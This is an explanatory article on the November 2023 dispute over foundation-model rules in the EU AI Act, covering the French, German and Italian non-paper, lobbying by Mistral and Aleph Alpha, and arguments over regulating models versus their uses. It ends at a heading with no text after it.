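# Mistral, Aleph Alpha and the Lobbying over the EU AI Act in November 2023

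## What did France, Germany and Italy propose in November 2023?

In November 2023, the governments of France, Germany and Italy came out against binding rules for foundation models in the AI Act, the European Union's regulation on artificial intelligence, which was then close to agreement. A foundation model is a large model trained on broad data that developers can adapt to many tasks, as OpenAI adapted its GPT models to make ChatGPT. The three governments wanted developers to follow codes of conduct and produce one compulsory document, with no penalties at first. The European Parliament and other EU countries wanted the Act itself to impose duties on developers, and Fortune (2023) described the bill as "faltering in the home stretch". Mistral AI in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany, which both develop foundation models, had argued for the same position as the three governments.

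### The AI Act and the gap in its first draft

The European Commission proposed the act in April 2021. The riskier an AI system's use, the stricter the act's requirements. It bans a few uses, including social scoring, according to SCL's *European Parliament adopts AI Act with overwhelming majority* (2023). High-risk systems, such as those that help courts interpret the law or immigration offices examine asylum claims, are allowed, but their providers (the companies that develop them or sell them under their own name) must meet requirements on data quality, technical documentation and human oversight. For most other systems, the draft did little more than encourage voluntary codes of conduct (Article 69).

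This scheme depends on the purpose the provider states for a system, but a foundation model has no single purpose. The same model can write advertising copy or summarise an asylum file. The 2021 draft had no provisions for such models because few people outside the field knew of them, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing's *AI Act at risk* (2023). Later in 2021 Slovenia, then chairing the Council of the EU, where the member states' governments sit, added an article confirming that general-purpose AI as such fell outside the act. Duties would begin only when somebody marketed or used it for a specific regulated purpose. The company doing so would be responsible for a model it had not built and might not be able to inspect. The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 made this gap hard to ignore because it gave the general public a product with no particular purpose.

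The act needed the consent of both the Parliament and the Council to become law. The two institutions first adopt their own versions, then settle the differences with the Commission in a trilogue, a series of closed negotiations. Politicians meet for the main sessions, and their staff hold technical meetings in between. Spain held the Council's six-month presidency in the second half of 2023, so it spoke for all the member states and needed a mandate from them.

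### What was already on the table

The Council of the EU had adopted its version on 6 December 2022, days after ChatGPT appeared. Its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022) covered "general purpose AI systems", defined as those performing generally applicable functions, such as answering questions, translating or generating video. The definition included open-source software and models sold in pre-trained form. A system that might be used as a high-risk system, or as part of one, would have to meet the high-risk requirements. Its provider would assess its own compliance, keep technical documentation for ten years and give the necessary information to companies building high-risk products on the system.

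Those duties would start only once the Commission had adopted a further act adapting them to general-purpose systems. The Commission would have up to 18 months after the law took effect to do this, and the member states would keep the final say over the act. A provider could also avoid the duties by excluding all high-risk uses in its instructions, provided it did so in good faith and had no sufficient reason to expect misuse.

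Even so, the text outlined binding law, and the member states' ambassadors agreed unanimously on 18 November 2022 to send it to ministers. France, which held the Council presidency earlier that year, had overseen the first draft to include specific duties for general-purpose AI. France, Germany and Italy reversed their position a year later.

Parliament went much further. On 14 June 2023 it adopted its version by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions. Article 28b of the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023) gave every provider of a foundation model duties to fulfil before release, whatever the eventual use and even if the model was free and open source. The provider would have to:

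- identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law, and document the risks that remained;
- check its data sources for suitability and bias;
- reach appropriate levels of performance, predictability, safety and cybersecurity, and have independent experts help to evaluate them;
- reduce energy use, once the relevant standards existed;
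- write technical documentation for the companies building on the model, run a quality management system, and register the model in an EU database.

Developers of generative models, which produce text, images, audio or video, had to add safeguards against illegal output and publish a summary of the copyrighted material in their training data.

Spain's presidency sought a compromise that placed more duties on more capable models. According to the European AI Forum's *Regulation of Foundation Models / General Purpose AI in the EU AI Act* (2023), a statement that Aleph Alpha co-signed, the presidency's report for the 24 October trilogue contained three tiers, with transparency requirements for all foundation models and additional ones for "very capable" models. This amounted to a two-tier approach for the models themselves. Negotiators seemed to converge on it at the October session, and Parliament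 gave up its plan to bind all foundation models equally.

According to Taylor Wessing's summary, the presidency's draft of 5 November would have required every provider to document its model's performance and limits and show that it complied with copyright law. Providers of the most powerful models would also have had to register them, assess their systemic risks (roughly, risks to society at large) and submit to audits. The Council wanted the Commission to set the criteria for "most powerful" within 18 months of the act's entry into force, while Parliament wanted them in the act itself. Separately, a provider that licensed a general-purpose product to a company for a high-risk use would have had to name the possible high-risk uses and give the company the information it needed.

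An enforcement plan followed two days later. Akin Gump's *Further Progress on Clarifying Obligations on AI Foundation Models* (2023) describes how the Commission alone would investigate and enforce some of these duties, after a complaint or on its own initiative, and could demand access to a model. "High-impact" models would face adversarial evaluations, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. Spain also proposed ending the exemptions for models with freely available source code, according to *AI Act, co-legislators attempt to reach agreement on foundation models*, a report by the Brussels news agency Agence Europe.

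### The breakdown and the weeks after it

Several delegations openly opposed any rules for foundation models on 9 November, in the Council's working party on telecommunications, where national officials prepare the Council's position. France, Germany and Italy were the most influential of them. The presidency was due to negotiate on this subject with Parliament's team the next day. *AI Act* (2023), by the German news service Table.Media, reported on 13 November that the presidency no longer had a clear mandate and that Parliament's representatives left the room together. Taylor Wessing, which treats the two meetings as one, says they left two hours before the planned end.

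Kai Zenner, an adviser to the German MEP Axel Voss, was among those who walked out. He said that on that Friday he would have given the act a "maybe 0% or 10%" chance, according to *After unexpected roadblock, AI Act negotiations move forward under pressure*, an article from the privacy professionals' association IAPP. By the following Wednesday, he again put the odds of finishing in time at even. The article names only France and Germany as leaders of the resistance, so Italy's role may have been less visible at this stage.

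On Saturday 18 November the three governments circulated a joint non-paper, an informal document setting out their position. The Commission answered a day later with a compromise text. It replaced "foundation model" with "general-purpose AI model", the term kept in the final law. All providers would have to document their models in model cards, and models posing a systemic risk, measured at first by the computing power involved, would be subject to extra monitoring. The text also included non-binding codes of practice and did not mention sanctions.

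Representatives of the three institutions discussed that text on 21 November without agreeing. The member states arranged to try again among themselves on 23 November, according to Agence Europe's *AI Act, EU Member States to meet on 23 November*, but the deadlock continued. Agence Europe's *'AI Act', European co-legislators still looking for solutions to break deadlock* reports that the Council's and Parliament's negotiators also made no progress when they met on 27 November. Parliament's side would accept a code of conduct only in addition to basic duties for all providers and binding rules on cybersecurity, evaluation and testing for models with systemic risk. The Spanish presidency replied that it did not intend to go beyond codes of conduct. Spain had drafted the two tiers, but within three weeks it was defending, at least for the moment, something close to the three governments' position.

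The ambassadors were to revisit the mandate on 1 December, before the trilogue due on 6 December. Dragoș Tudorache, who led the negotiations for Parliament together with Brando Benifei, called that "the last date". Belgium would take over the Council presidency in January 2024, and the European elections were due that June. The negotiators reached a compromise in December, on terms that differed from the non-paper's.

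### The non-paper, step by step

In *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act*, Italy, France and Germany wrote that the act regulates the application of AI and not "the technology as such". They argued that the risks lie in how people apply AI systems. They therefore asked for a clear distinction between models and general-purpose AI systems, and said that rules for the systems suited a risk-based law better. The act could then cover ChatGPT, which is a system, but would not cover the GPT model inside it.

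For the models, the three countries opposed "un-tested norms" and proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" in the meantime. The codes could follow the principles of the Hiroshima process, the G7's joint work on AI, and the approach of Article 69 of the draft act, which provided for voluntary codes.

The only "mandatory" element was the model card, a document on how a model works, what it can do and where its limits lie. Each developer would have to define one and make it available for every foundation model. The governments suggested that a card could include, for example, the number of parameters (the values a model learns in training), the intended use and potential limitations, the results of studies on bias, and red-teaming, which means attacking a model to find its weaknesses. The cards would be based on best practice "within the developers community", so the companies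 that had to meet the standard would set much of it themselves. The non-paper does not identify the legal provision that would make the card compulsory.

An AI governance body "could" help write guidelines and check how developers applied the cards. Companies would have an easy way to report a developer that broke the code, and the authority should make any suspected violation public. No sanctions would apply in the first phase, so this publicity would be the only pressure on a developer who ignored the rules.

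The governments left open the possibility of sanctions later but did not commit to them. First, an observation period of unspecified length would have to pass. Others would also have to repeatedly observe and report breaches of the transparency requirements that developers left uncorrected. After an analysis of the failures and an impact assessment, "a sanction system could then be set up".

The governments rejected the two-tier approach in a single sentence, without giving a reason. This rejection is the part of their proposal that is hardest to reconcile with a concern for European companies, because the upper tier would mainly have applied to the leading developers, most of them from outside Europe. Dropping it would also have spared OpenAI and Google the stricter duties.

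### An example: a misleading model card

Suppose a developer releases a model and states in its model card that red-teaming found no serious weaknesses. In fact, within an hour its testers had got the model to give usable instructions for a cyberattack.

Under the non-paper, the developer appears to have met the compulsory requirement by publishing a card. The card's content is false, which ought to count as a breach, since the card must include the relevant information on the model's limits. The governance body might check the card, but the governments gave it no stated power to demand the test records or access to the model. If a rival company reports the problem, the authority publishes the suspicion. The developer can then correct the card, or do nothing and pay no fine. If it and other developers continue like this through the observation period, the EU might begin work on penalties,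 which would presumably apply to later conduct.

The nearest equivalents to a model card in Parliament's text were the technical documentation and the entry in the EU database, which had to describe the model's capabilities and limits, its foreseeable risks, any risks left unmitigated and the results of internal and external tests. Much of this overlaps with what the three governments wanted on a card. But Parliament's text would also have required the developer to deal with the weakness before release, or document why it could not, so a developer that made the false statement would probably have broken the rules already.

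Authorities could fine a developer that breached the duties for foundation models up to €10 million or 2% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever was higher. The maximum would be €10 million for a start-up with a turnover of €30 million and €100 million for a company with a turnover of €5 billion. Authorities would have to consider the company's size and whether it had acted deliberately, and they could issue a warning or an order instead of a fine. A developer that repeated the false claim when a national authority asked for information could face a separate fine of up to €5 million or 1% of turnover.

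Parliament's version also had a weak point here. Its specific penalty for misleading information covered answers to authorities and to the bodies that certify products, but not statements to the public. If the developer kept accurate files and an accurate database entry, and made the false statement only in a model card on its website, a regulator would have had to find a breach elsewhere in Article 28b.

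## How did Mistral and Aleph Alpha reach their governments, and was it capture?

Both companies had direct access to the top of their governments in the months before the non-paper, and both wanted what it proposed. Lobbying watchdogs concluded in March 2024 that this was industry capture, meaning that rule-makers come to serve the industry instead of the public. There is strong evidence that the companies had this access, but much weaker evidence that it changed either government's mind.

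### Mistral and the French state

Arthur Mensch and his co-founders set up Mistral AI in April 2023. Just over two months later, when the company had 22 employees, its representatives met Roberto Viola, head of the European Commission's digital department, to discuss generative AI. Corporate Europe Observatory (2024), a group that campaigns against corporate influence in Brussels, reported the meeting in an article that draws on research by two similar organisations, Observatoire des Multinationales in France and LobbyControl in Germany.

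President Emmanuel Macron also hosted Mistral and another French start-up, Dust, for dinner at the Élysée Palace. Dust's founder, Stanislas Polu, wrote afterwards that he had said something one week and seen "the highest instance of the state" make an announcement based on it the next. Corporate Europe Observatory takes this as a sign that the dinner shaped French policy on the AI Act. But Polu did not work for Mistral, and Corporate Europe Observatory does not identify the announcement. His remark shows how quickly a founder could reach the president, but it is little evidence of how France formed its policy on foundation models.

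Mensch and Cédric O, Mistral's best-connected co-founder, both sat on the advisory committee on generative AI that Élisabeth Borne created as prime minister, alongside members from Meta, Google, Renault and Dassault Systèmes. O was a founding member of Macron's party, En Marche, and treasurer of the 2017 campaign, according to a biography from Prairie, a French AI research institute. He advised the president and the prime minister on the digital economy from May 2017, became digital minister in March 2019 and left in May 2022. In April 2023 he became a co-founder and shareholder of Mistral through his consulting firm, Nopeunteo, and advised the company on public affairs until February 2024. These dates come from the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 45* (2026), the record of a hearing where O testified.

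In *Europe’s quest to lead in AI regulation is in serious doubt*, Meyer (2023) described O as leading Mistral's lobbying while the three governments were holding up the act. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, which works on the risks of advanced AI, told O on X that former officeholders "should not engage in political activities related to their former portfolio".

### What O could and could not do

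A former French minister who wants paid work in a company within three years of leaving office must first ask the HATVP, the High Authority for Transparency in Public Life. O asked in May and June 2022 about opening a consulting firm. The authority agreed, on conditions that it set out in the HATVP's *Délibération n° 2022-189 du 14 juin 2022* (2022):

- **Ministries.** Until 20 May 2025 he could not work for the ministries responsible for the economy, finance, local government and digital affairs, or approach them in any way, lobbying included. For the public accounts ministry the limit ended on 6 July 2023.
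- **People.** He could not approach ministers who had served alongside him and were still in office, or his own former staff and those of certain other ministers if they still held public posts. This lasted three years from the end of his working relationship with each person.
- **Companies.** He could not work for, advise or invest in a company that he had supervised, contracted with or helped the state take decisions about as a minister in the previous three years, or a company closely tied to one.

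Corporate Europe Observatory overstates the condition when it writes that the authority forbade O to own shares in tech companies. Mistral did not exist when he was a minister, so he could not have supervised it or advised on its affairs. The authority did enforce the rule on companies he had dealt with. The HATVP's *Délibération n° 2022-407 du 2 novembre 2022* (2022) barred him from joining the board of Atos, a French IT group, because his office had advised on subsidies that the state gave Atos in 2021.

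The lobbying limits were a more serious constraint on his work for Mistral. Throughout the AI Act negotiations, they covered the digital and economy ministries and Bruno Le Maire, who was economy minister in O's time and still held the post in November 2023. The HATVP's *Délibération n° 2023-244 du 7 novembre 2023* (2023), which cleared O to join the board of the consultancy Artefact, repeated similar limits two days before the revolt in the Council's working party. But the conditions did not mention public statements, the EU institutions or the president, who under the French constitution is not a member of the government. To show a breach, a critic would need evidence that O approached one of the ministries or people on the list, and Corporate Europe Observatory cites no specific contact of that kind. His committee seat is harder to judge, since the government itself had chosen to take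 his advice.

In the Senate on 20 December 2023, the centrist senator Catherine Morin-Desailly said that O had influenced the French position, tried to weaken the EU's rules and made himself the best advocate of the American giants (Sénat, 2023). She asked how a former minister with a stake in the outcome could sit on a committee meant to inform public policy. Morin-Desailly had already taken a position on the act. She had co-written the Senate's March 2023 report on the draft, *Rapport d'information* (Gattolin, Morin-Desailly and colleagues, 2023), and the Senate had asked Brussels for specific duties on general-purpose AI.

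Jean-Noël Barrot, the digital minister, replied that checking former ministers for conflicts of interest was the authority's job. He denied that private interests had dictated France's position and said the government had listened to everyone concerned and been guided only by the general interest. He argued that Europe had fallen behind the American tech companies once and had to be ahead in AI to escape their dominance. Morin-Desailly answered that O had never declared Mistral to the authority. The record contains no reply from Barrot on this point.

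Whether O had to declare Mistral depends on how one classes his role there. The authority's 2022 opinion only suggested that he consult it before taking on a client or a stake in the digital sector, but it required a new request for any new professional activity within the three years. He could therefore skip the consultation if Mistral was one more client and investment for the consulting firm, but he had to file a request if co-founding it was a new paid activity. In June 2024 the authority confirmed that it had opened a file on him, according to Electron Libre's *The HATVP is investigating a case against Cédric O* (2024). That September, the HATVP's *Délibération n° 2024-222 du 27 septembre 2024* (2024) cleared his next company, in education, under comparable limits and without mentioning Mistral.

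O's shares have "reportedly earned him 23 million euros", according to Corporate Europe Observatory, but this was probably a paper gain. Mistral's December 2023 funding round valued the company at €2 billion, according to AFP's *French AI start-up Mistral AI raises 385 mn euros* (2023). A stake of about 1.15% would have been worth €23 million at that price, and the watchdog does not report that he sold any shares. This makes little difference to the charge of a conflict of interest, since a shareholder gains or loses with the company even if he has not sold any shares.

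### O's testimony

On 13 May 2026, O testified under oath to a National Assembly committee investigating France's digital dependence. The rapporteur, Cyrielle Chatelain, suggested that his position on the AI Act had shifted between his time in government and his time at Mistral. O replied that it had not changed by one iota. He said the discussion had begun while he was a minister, but the provisions he objected to had appeared only "in September 2023".

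That date is too late for rules on general-purpose AI as such. The European Commission pointed out in its reply to the French Senate that the member states had agreed a position on such AI by December 2022. France oversaw the first Council draft with specific duties during its presidency, and O ran digital policy until six weeks before that presidency ended. Parliament's text of June 2023 then placed duties on every foundation model, whatever its use. That month, O helped to start an open letter from European companies against the act, so he was objecting in public three months before the date he gave.

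His answer is easier to defend if read more narrowly. Much of his complaint at the hearing was about duties that begin once a model passes a certain level of computing power. Parliament's June text had no such threshold, and the negotiators discussed stricter duties for the most capable models only that autumn. September is roughly the right date for that idea, but it does not explain the letter.

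Critics prefer to quote what O said at a technology conference in New York in 2022: "As far as I'm concerned, we need more regulation." He was willing to accept different frameworks in the EU and the US to get it. Corporate Europe Observatory contrasts this with his later lobbying and says he was still secretary of state at the time, but he had probably left office. Unfinished Live's *Cédric O*, a speaker's page for a New York conference on 21–24 September, lists him as "Former Minister" and says he had led French digital policy "for the past five years", counting from 2017. If that was the event, he had been out of office for four months. The page does not include the remark, so he may have made it elsewhere.

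Even with the right date, the quotation is weak evidence of a reversal. It does not mention models, and a person can want strict rules for uses of AI but none for the underlying models. At the hearing O regretted the delay to the act's high-risk rules and said some should be tougher, including those affecting AI for children, his new company's market. The duties in the French presidency's draft are harder to reconcile with his claim because his government drafted them in his own field, though he may have disagreed with them privately.

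### Aleph Alpha and the German government

Aleph Alpha, based in Heidelberg, had 12 meetings with ministers and state secretaries (the senior officials directly below a minister) between June and November 2023, according to a count published by Corporate Europe Observatory. The officials it met included Chancellor Olaf Scholz, the economy minister Robert Habeck and the digital minister Volker Wissing. In August the company's founder, Jonas Andrulis, met the whole government as a guest at the cabinet's retreat in Meseberg.

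LobbyControl obtained lobbying papers in which Aleph Alpha insisted that the law should regulate applications of AI and not the models, which became the German government's position too. In October, French, German and Italian officials met industry representatives to discuss industrial cooperation on AI. Habeck said afterwards that Europe needed "innovation-friendly regulation on AI, including general purpose AI". The watchdogs thought he sounded like a spokesman for the tech industry. Taken literally, though, he still accepted some regulation of general-purpose AI. The November non-paper rejected binding duties for the models.

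Aleph Alpha spent very little on this lobbying. In its entry in the Bundestag's lobby register, *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2025), it declared that it spent between €30,001 and €40,000 on lobbying in 2023 and used staff time equal to 0.35 of a full-time post. That is less than two days a week, spread over five named people, including Andrulis. These self-reported figures exclude lobbying by the two trade associations it belonged to. The company first registered on 17 August 2023, more than two months after the start of the period in which the watchdogs counted the meetings.

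Twelve meetings at this level, for so little money, suggest that the ministers were keen to meet Andrulis. Meyer called the government an "enthusiastic champion" of Aleph Alpha. It had reason to be, since the company's backers included SAP and Bosch, two of the country's largest companies, and Germany had no other AI developer of comparable standing when Aleph Alpha announced funding of nearly €500 million in early November.

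### The Microsoft investment

In February 2024 Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft. Microsoft was to invest €15 million and to train and distribute Mistral's models on its servers. Mistral had spent the previous year arguing that heavy rules would prevent Europe from having a "sovereign" AI industry. The tech journalist Luca Bertuzzi asked whether the deal had been in preparation during the negotiations. He reported that many people involved in the negotiations had noticed that Microsoft, Google and other large companies lobbied less towards the end, because Mistral was doing the "dirty work" for them.

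Green members of the European Parliament asked commissioners Thierry Breton and Margrethe Vestager to examine whether Mistral had served as a front for Microsoft, in breach of the rules on lobbying transparency and conflicts of interest. Corporate Europe Observatory reports that the Commission said it would also look into the two companies' partnership under competition law.

The dates leave Bertuzzi's question open. Negotiators reached their deal on the act less than three months before the announcement, so the two companies could have begun talking during the final negotiations or just after them. Corporate Europe Observatory gives no starting date for the talks.

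The size of Microsoft's investment is weak evidence that Mistral was a front. At the December valuation, €15 million would have bought about 0.75% of the company, and the Californian fund Andreessen Horowitz had just led a round of €385 million. Access to Microsoft's servers and customers may have mattered more to Mistral than the money. But the two companies could want the same thing without a secret arrangement. Microsoft was OpenAI's main partner, and the non-paper would have spared both OpenAI's and Mistral's models from binding duties. Large companies had good reason to keep quiet while a popular French start-up argued against those duties, whether or not anyone had asked it to.

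### Was it capture?

The watchdogs document companies' access to officials with names, dates and numbers, but they lack a good comparison. Corporate Europe Observatory found that 78% of senior Commission officials' meetings on AI in 2023 were with corporate interests, and that Google's chief executive met three commissioners in a single day. That supports the complaint that business crowded out other voices in Brussels. But the group doesn't count the meetings on AI that German ministers held with researchers or consumer organisations, so it is hard to tell how unusual Aleph Alpha's 12 meetings were. Barrot also gave no numbers to support his assurance that the French government had listened to everyone.

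The companies' and governments' positions also match closely, especially in Germany, where Aleph Alpha's own papers contain the distinction between models and applications that the non-paper later relied on. However, either government could have taken that distinction from the act's 2021 drafts, which were already based on it, or from the American companies, which were making the same argument in 2023.

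The main rival to lobbying as an explanation is that France and Germany already wanted national AI champions and would have resisted strict rules anyway. Evidence of this ambition predates the lobbying. As the HATVP recorded in its opinion on Atos, O's duties as minister included developing French digital companies, and in 2021 the state was subsidising quantum computing, 5G and cloud services. In Berlin, an internal memo from the economy ministry (BMWK) in April 2023 recommended "making the BMWK visible" in AI because the subject was getting so much media coverage. The memo predates every meeting in the watchdogs' count. It shows that the ministry wanted to be associated with an AI success, but it contains no objection to regulation.

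France went further and invested in Mistral. Bpifrance, the state investment bank, took part in the company's first two funding rounds, in June and December 2023, for amounts it would not disclose, according to Electron Libre's *The BPI’s Opaque Dual Investment in Mistral AI*. It was still a shareholder in September 2025, when Caisse des Dépôts' *Mistral AI raises €1.7B to accelerate technological progress with AI* (2025) listed it among the existing investors joining a new round. In November 2026, Mensch had to deny that the company was Macron's "personal project" and said that support for AI crossed political lines, as eNCA's *Mistral AI not French president's 'personal project'* (2026) reported. The state's investment strengthens the rival explanation, because a government that has put money into a company has reason to care about its future without being lobbied. It also weakens Barrot's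 defence, because in November 2023 France was negotiating the rules for a company in which its state bank held shares.

The ambition for champions cannot fully explain the later resistance, however. Both governments had it in 2022 and still joined the unanimous agreement that November on binding duties for general-purpose AI. Those duties were weaker than Parliament's and had generous exceptions, so part of the resistance was probably a reaction to Parliament's much stricter text. ChatGPT had also made the issue more important. But Mistral did not exist in 2022, and by the autumn of 2023 each government had a promising domestic company whose founder could tell ministers in person that the rules would hurt it.

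Most likely, the two governments already wanted to support European AI and help these companies, and the companies gave them a specific demand to adopt. Whether this was capture depends on whether ministers weighed the companies' claims against the risks of unregulated models or simply accepted them. There is some reason to suspect capture, because the non-paper rejected the two-tier approach without explanation, even though that approach would have mainly burdened the companies' American rivals.

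## Should the law regulate the models or only their uses?

Mistral and Aleph Alpha based their case on the principle that the law should regulate how people use AI models, not the models themselves. This approach works well for harms that depend on the setting, such as an unfair hiring decision, but badly for defects and dangerous abilities that a model acquires in training, because the companies that build on the model often cannot detect or remove them.

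### The case for regulating only uses

Mensch made the argument in a November 2023 statement, which the programmer Simon Willison quoted on his blog. He described a foundation model as the engine behind some AI applications and wrote, "We cannot regulate an engine devoid of usage." He pointed out that the law bans malware but not the programming language C, which people can use to write it. He saw language models as a more abstract way of programming computers and thought "nothing in their behaviour justifies a change in the regulatory framework".

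A practical argument for regulating uses is that a model's developer does not know whether a customer will use it to sort job applications or write birthday cards. The same mistake can ruin an applicant's prospects but hardly matter in a birthday card. The company that deploys the model knows its users and how much an error could harm them. It can add filters, have a person check the results, or decide not to use AI at all. Bitkom, the German digital industry association, backed the three governments partly on the grounds that a model provider can neither foresee nor fully prevent the effects of applications that others build.

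Mensch had already applied this division of labour to his own product. Mistral's first model, Mistral 7B, came out in autumn 2023 without any moderation. Sifted's *It is up to developers — not builders — to make AI safe* (2023) reported that it could give detailed instructions for making a bomb, which ChatGPT, Google's Bard and Meta's Llama refused to provide. "It was not a mistake," Mensch said. He thought the safest method was to build a model that can answer anything and then instruct it on what to refuse, a step he left to the application maker. He accepted, though, that companies like Mistral should supply the tools for it.

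At his hearing in May 2026, Cédric O said, crediting the computer scientist Luc Julia, that no regulation covers hammers but nobody may hit a person with one. According to the Assemblée nationale's record, he objected that the act's duties for powerful models apply whether the model helps the weather service study clouds or recommends cat videos. He would have accepted strong duties for companies with so many users that society depends on them. *How to Comply With the EU’s AI Act*, an article DeepLearning.AI published after the 2025 code of practice, similarly argues that removing the inherent risk of electric motors would make them useless.

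These comparisons are weaker than they seem. EU consumer product law does cover hammers, since a manufacturer may not sell one whose head flies off in normal use. The manufacturer is responsible for that defect, even though the user is responsible for the blow. C is also a poor match for a language model. A published standard defines how C behaves, and a programmer can trace an error to a line of code, whereas nobody wrote down the patterns that a model learned in training. Chatelain, the rapporteur, told O that a hammer does not decide where it strikes. She meant social media algorithms, a different technology, but a model's users also get results they did not specify.

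### What only the developer can do

Fourteen AI specialists, including the Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio, Raja Chatila and Nicolas Miailhe, published a reply in *Le Monde* on 27 November 2023. In *Renoncer à un encadrement juridique ambitieux de l’intelligence artificielle* (2023), they wrote that foundation models are notoriously unreliable and that even their designers do not understand exactly how they work. If almost all the duties fell on the companies that build systems on these models, those companies would be responsible for faults in a component they had bought from a supplier with no responsibility for it. The specialists thought this would particularly hurt European manufacturers of aircraft, cars and energy equipment, whose success depends on reliable safety-critical parts. They wanted binding rules like Parliament's, including tests by independent experts before release and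 regularly afterwards.

Sandra Wachter, a professor of technology and regulation at Oxford, compared a foundation model to clay at a briefing held by the Science Media Center Germany on 7 December. The supplier knows that people will make vases and ashtrays from the clay, so it must make sure the material is not toxic. The potter and the buyer have their own responsibilities. She also described a mountain spring contaminated with lead, where the authorities make every household fit a filter but nobody cleans up the spring. She wanted action on both the models and their uses. In a statement to the Bundestag, Catelijne Muller said the industry was moving towards a small number of very large, general models, and she saw each one as a single source of error with wide effects.

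Wachter drew the opposite conclusion from the "no fixed purpose" argument. She said that if a model has so many uses that nobody can foresee the risks, it is by definition a high-risk technology. This goes too far, since most of those unforeseen uses may be harmless. But she was right that uncertainty about a product's uses is not in itself a reason to require less of its maker.

Rules for developers have limits too. *The EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, from the Brussels think tank Bruegel, notes that people can get around a model's safeguards in many ways. Models are also difficult to test from outside the company that developed them. Wachter compared red-teaming through a model's public interface to checking a house for dangers by questioning the doorman. A tester might get the model to explain how to build a bomb, which would reveal one problem, but she cannot search the model systematically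 for others. Companies that build products on someone else's model often can't do so either.

### An example: a biased recruitment tool

Suppose a company with ten employees builds a tool that reads CVs and recommends people for interview. The tool uses another firm's model, which the company pays to access over the internet. Before launch, the company runs 200 CVs through the tool twice, once with a man's name and once with a woman's. The tool recommends 80 of the CVs (40%) when they have men's names and 56 (28%) when they have women's.

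The company hides the names, which closes this gap. But a second test shows that the tool also marks down CVs that mention a career break for childcare or a women's football team. The bias could come from either of two places:

- The company may have given the tool its clients' past hires, most of them men, as examples of good candidates. Only the company can correct this, by choosing better examples. The model's developer has never seen them.
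- The model may have learned the association in training. The company can then hide more details, rewrite its instructions or switch to another model. It cannot examine the training data or retrain the model, and every other company using that model for recruitment has to discover the same fault for itself.

Recruitment is a high-risk use, so the small company would have to meet the act's high-risk requirements under either approach. Under the non-paper, the developer would give it a model card but would not have to correct the bias. Parliament's text would have required the developer to look for the bias and reduce it before release. Each company would then be responsible for the part it controls, although the tool could still be unfair.

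The German AI Association (2023), an industry group representing more than 400 companies, agreed with the three governments in a statement on 30 November that the act should focus on high-risk applications. But many of its members build on other companies' models. The association warned that, without enough documentation, these members would face a liability risk they could not adequately manage. They might use less AI, or buy it from developers rich enough to cover their customers' legal costs. European model developers could therefore lose customers under the light rules they wanted. The association supported a clear list of minimum requirements for model developers, which was more than the non-paper offered.

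In interviews reported in *Simplifying European AI Regulation* (2025), companies working with high-risk systems said they had difficulty getting the information they needed to comply, particularly with open-source models. This supports the case for making developers share information, but it does not show how much harm developers could prevent by changing the models themselves.

The recruitment company wants to obey the law, but someone who uses a model to write malware or plan an attack will not add the safeguards that Mensch left to application makers. The law can punish that person afterwards, as it can someone who writes malware in C, but before release, only the developer can limit what the model can do. Whether the law should require the developer to do so depends on how much more the model helps an attacker than a textbook or a search engine does. Mensch in effect answered that question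 when he asserted that nothing in the models' behaviour called for new rules, but he gave no measurements to support the claim.

### The letters in favour of binding rules

The AI4People Institute, a Brussels organisation that works on AI ethics, wrote to Macron, Scholz and the Italian prime minister, Giorgia Meloni, on 26 November. Luciano Floridi, who heads Yale's Digital Ethics Center, and the institute's president, Michelangelo Baracchi Bonvicini, signed *Urging the Approval of the EU AI Act* (2023) with 16 co-signatories. Most were professors of law, ethics or computing, including Virginia Dignum and Chatila, who also signed the article in *Le Monde*. They argued that:

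- companies writing their own rules may put profit before safety, and it was unclear who would monitor them;
- Europe would lose its lead in regulating AI;
- a lack of common rules would expose citizens to discrimination and loss of privacy, and favour rich companies over small ones.

Their best argument was that self-regulation gives a company that spends little on its code of conduct an advantage over one that takes it seriously. Philipp Hacker, a law professor who spoke alongside Wachter, added that a company can leave a voluntary scheme when it loses interest, as Twitter had done under Elon Musk.

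The letter was less precise about the law. The signatories asked the leaders to approve the act "in its original form", but the original 2021 draft had no rules for foundation models. The institute evidently meant Parliament's version, which it defended "entirely" in an accompanying statement, *The AI Act and the defense of the public good* (2023). The signatories also gave ChatGPT and Bard as examples of foundation models, although these are systems, which the three governments were willing to regulate.

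AI experts sent a second letter to the German government on 28 November. According to Jascha Bareis, a researcher at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, they warned that people would regard a weakened or failed act as "a historic failure" if it left out foundation models (*BigTech's Efforts to Derail the AI Act*, 2023). Bareis does not name the signatories. In a message to a mailing list for internet researchers, addressed to "researchers, policy makers, EU citizens", he called the text a petition and asked members to sign and share it. People without expertise in AI could therefore sign, so the number of signatures would be weak evidence of expert opinion.

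On 27 November, Amnesty International's secretary general, Agnès Callamard, told France, Germany and Italy to stop delaying the negotiations and not to give in to the industry's claim that the act would stifle innovation, Agence Europe reported. She wanted human rights protections in law before the EU's term ended in 2024, but in the quoted remarks she did not say whether those protections should apply to models or to uses. Three days later, Germany's data protection authorities opposed their own government's position by calling for regulation of foundation models, according to Table.Media.

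Netzwerk Autorenrechte, a network of 15 associations representing 16,500 authors and translators in Germany, Austria and Switzerland, had a different grievance. *European cultural communities call for human-centric and culture-friendly AI regulation*, its appeal to the three countries' leaders, asked them to reconsider their position and protect authors from "data theft". A law that covers only uses cannot easily address this complaint, because a developer copies the books while training the model, before anyone uses it. Industry groups answered that existing copyright law already covered this.

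### A poll on the public's view

On 29 November YouGov published a poll for Control AI, a group campaigning to keep foundation models in the act. YouGov surveyed 1,000 people in France, Germany, Italy and Spain. More than two-thirds supported regulating foundation models, and more than 80% wanted the companies that create AI models to be legally liable for damage, according to Davies's Euronews article *The new EU AI Act is under threat from lobbyists*.

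The majorities are too large to be a sampling accident, but the wording of the questions, which Davies does not reproduce, could have affected them. In her summary, the alternative to making developers liable is "shifting the blame" to users and small businesses, and a question in those terms would push people towards the sponsor's view. The result on liability is also only indirectly relevant, because liability determines who pays after harm occurs, while the negotiators were arguing about what a developer must do before releasing a model.

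### The letters from industry

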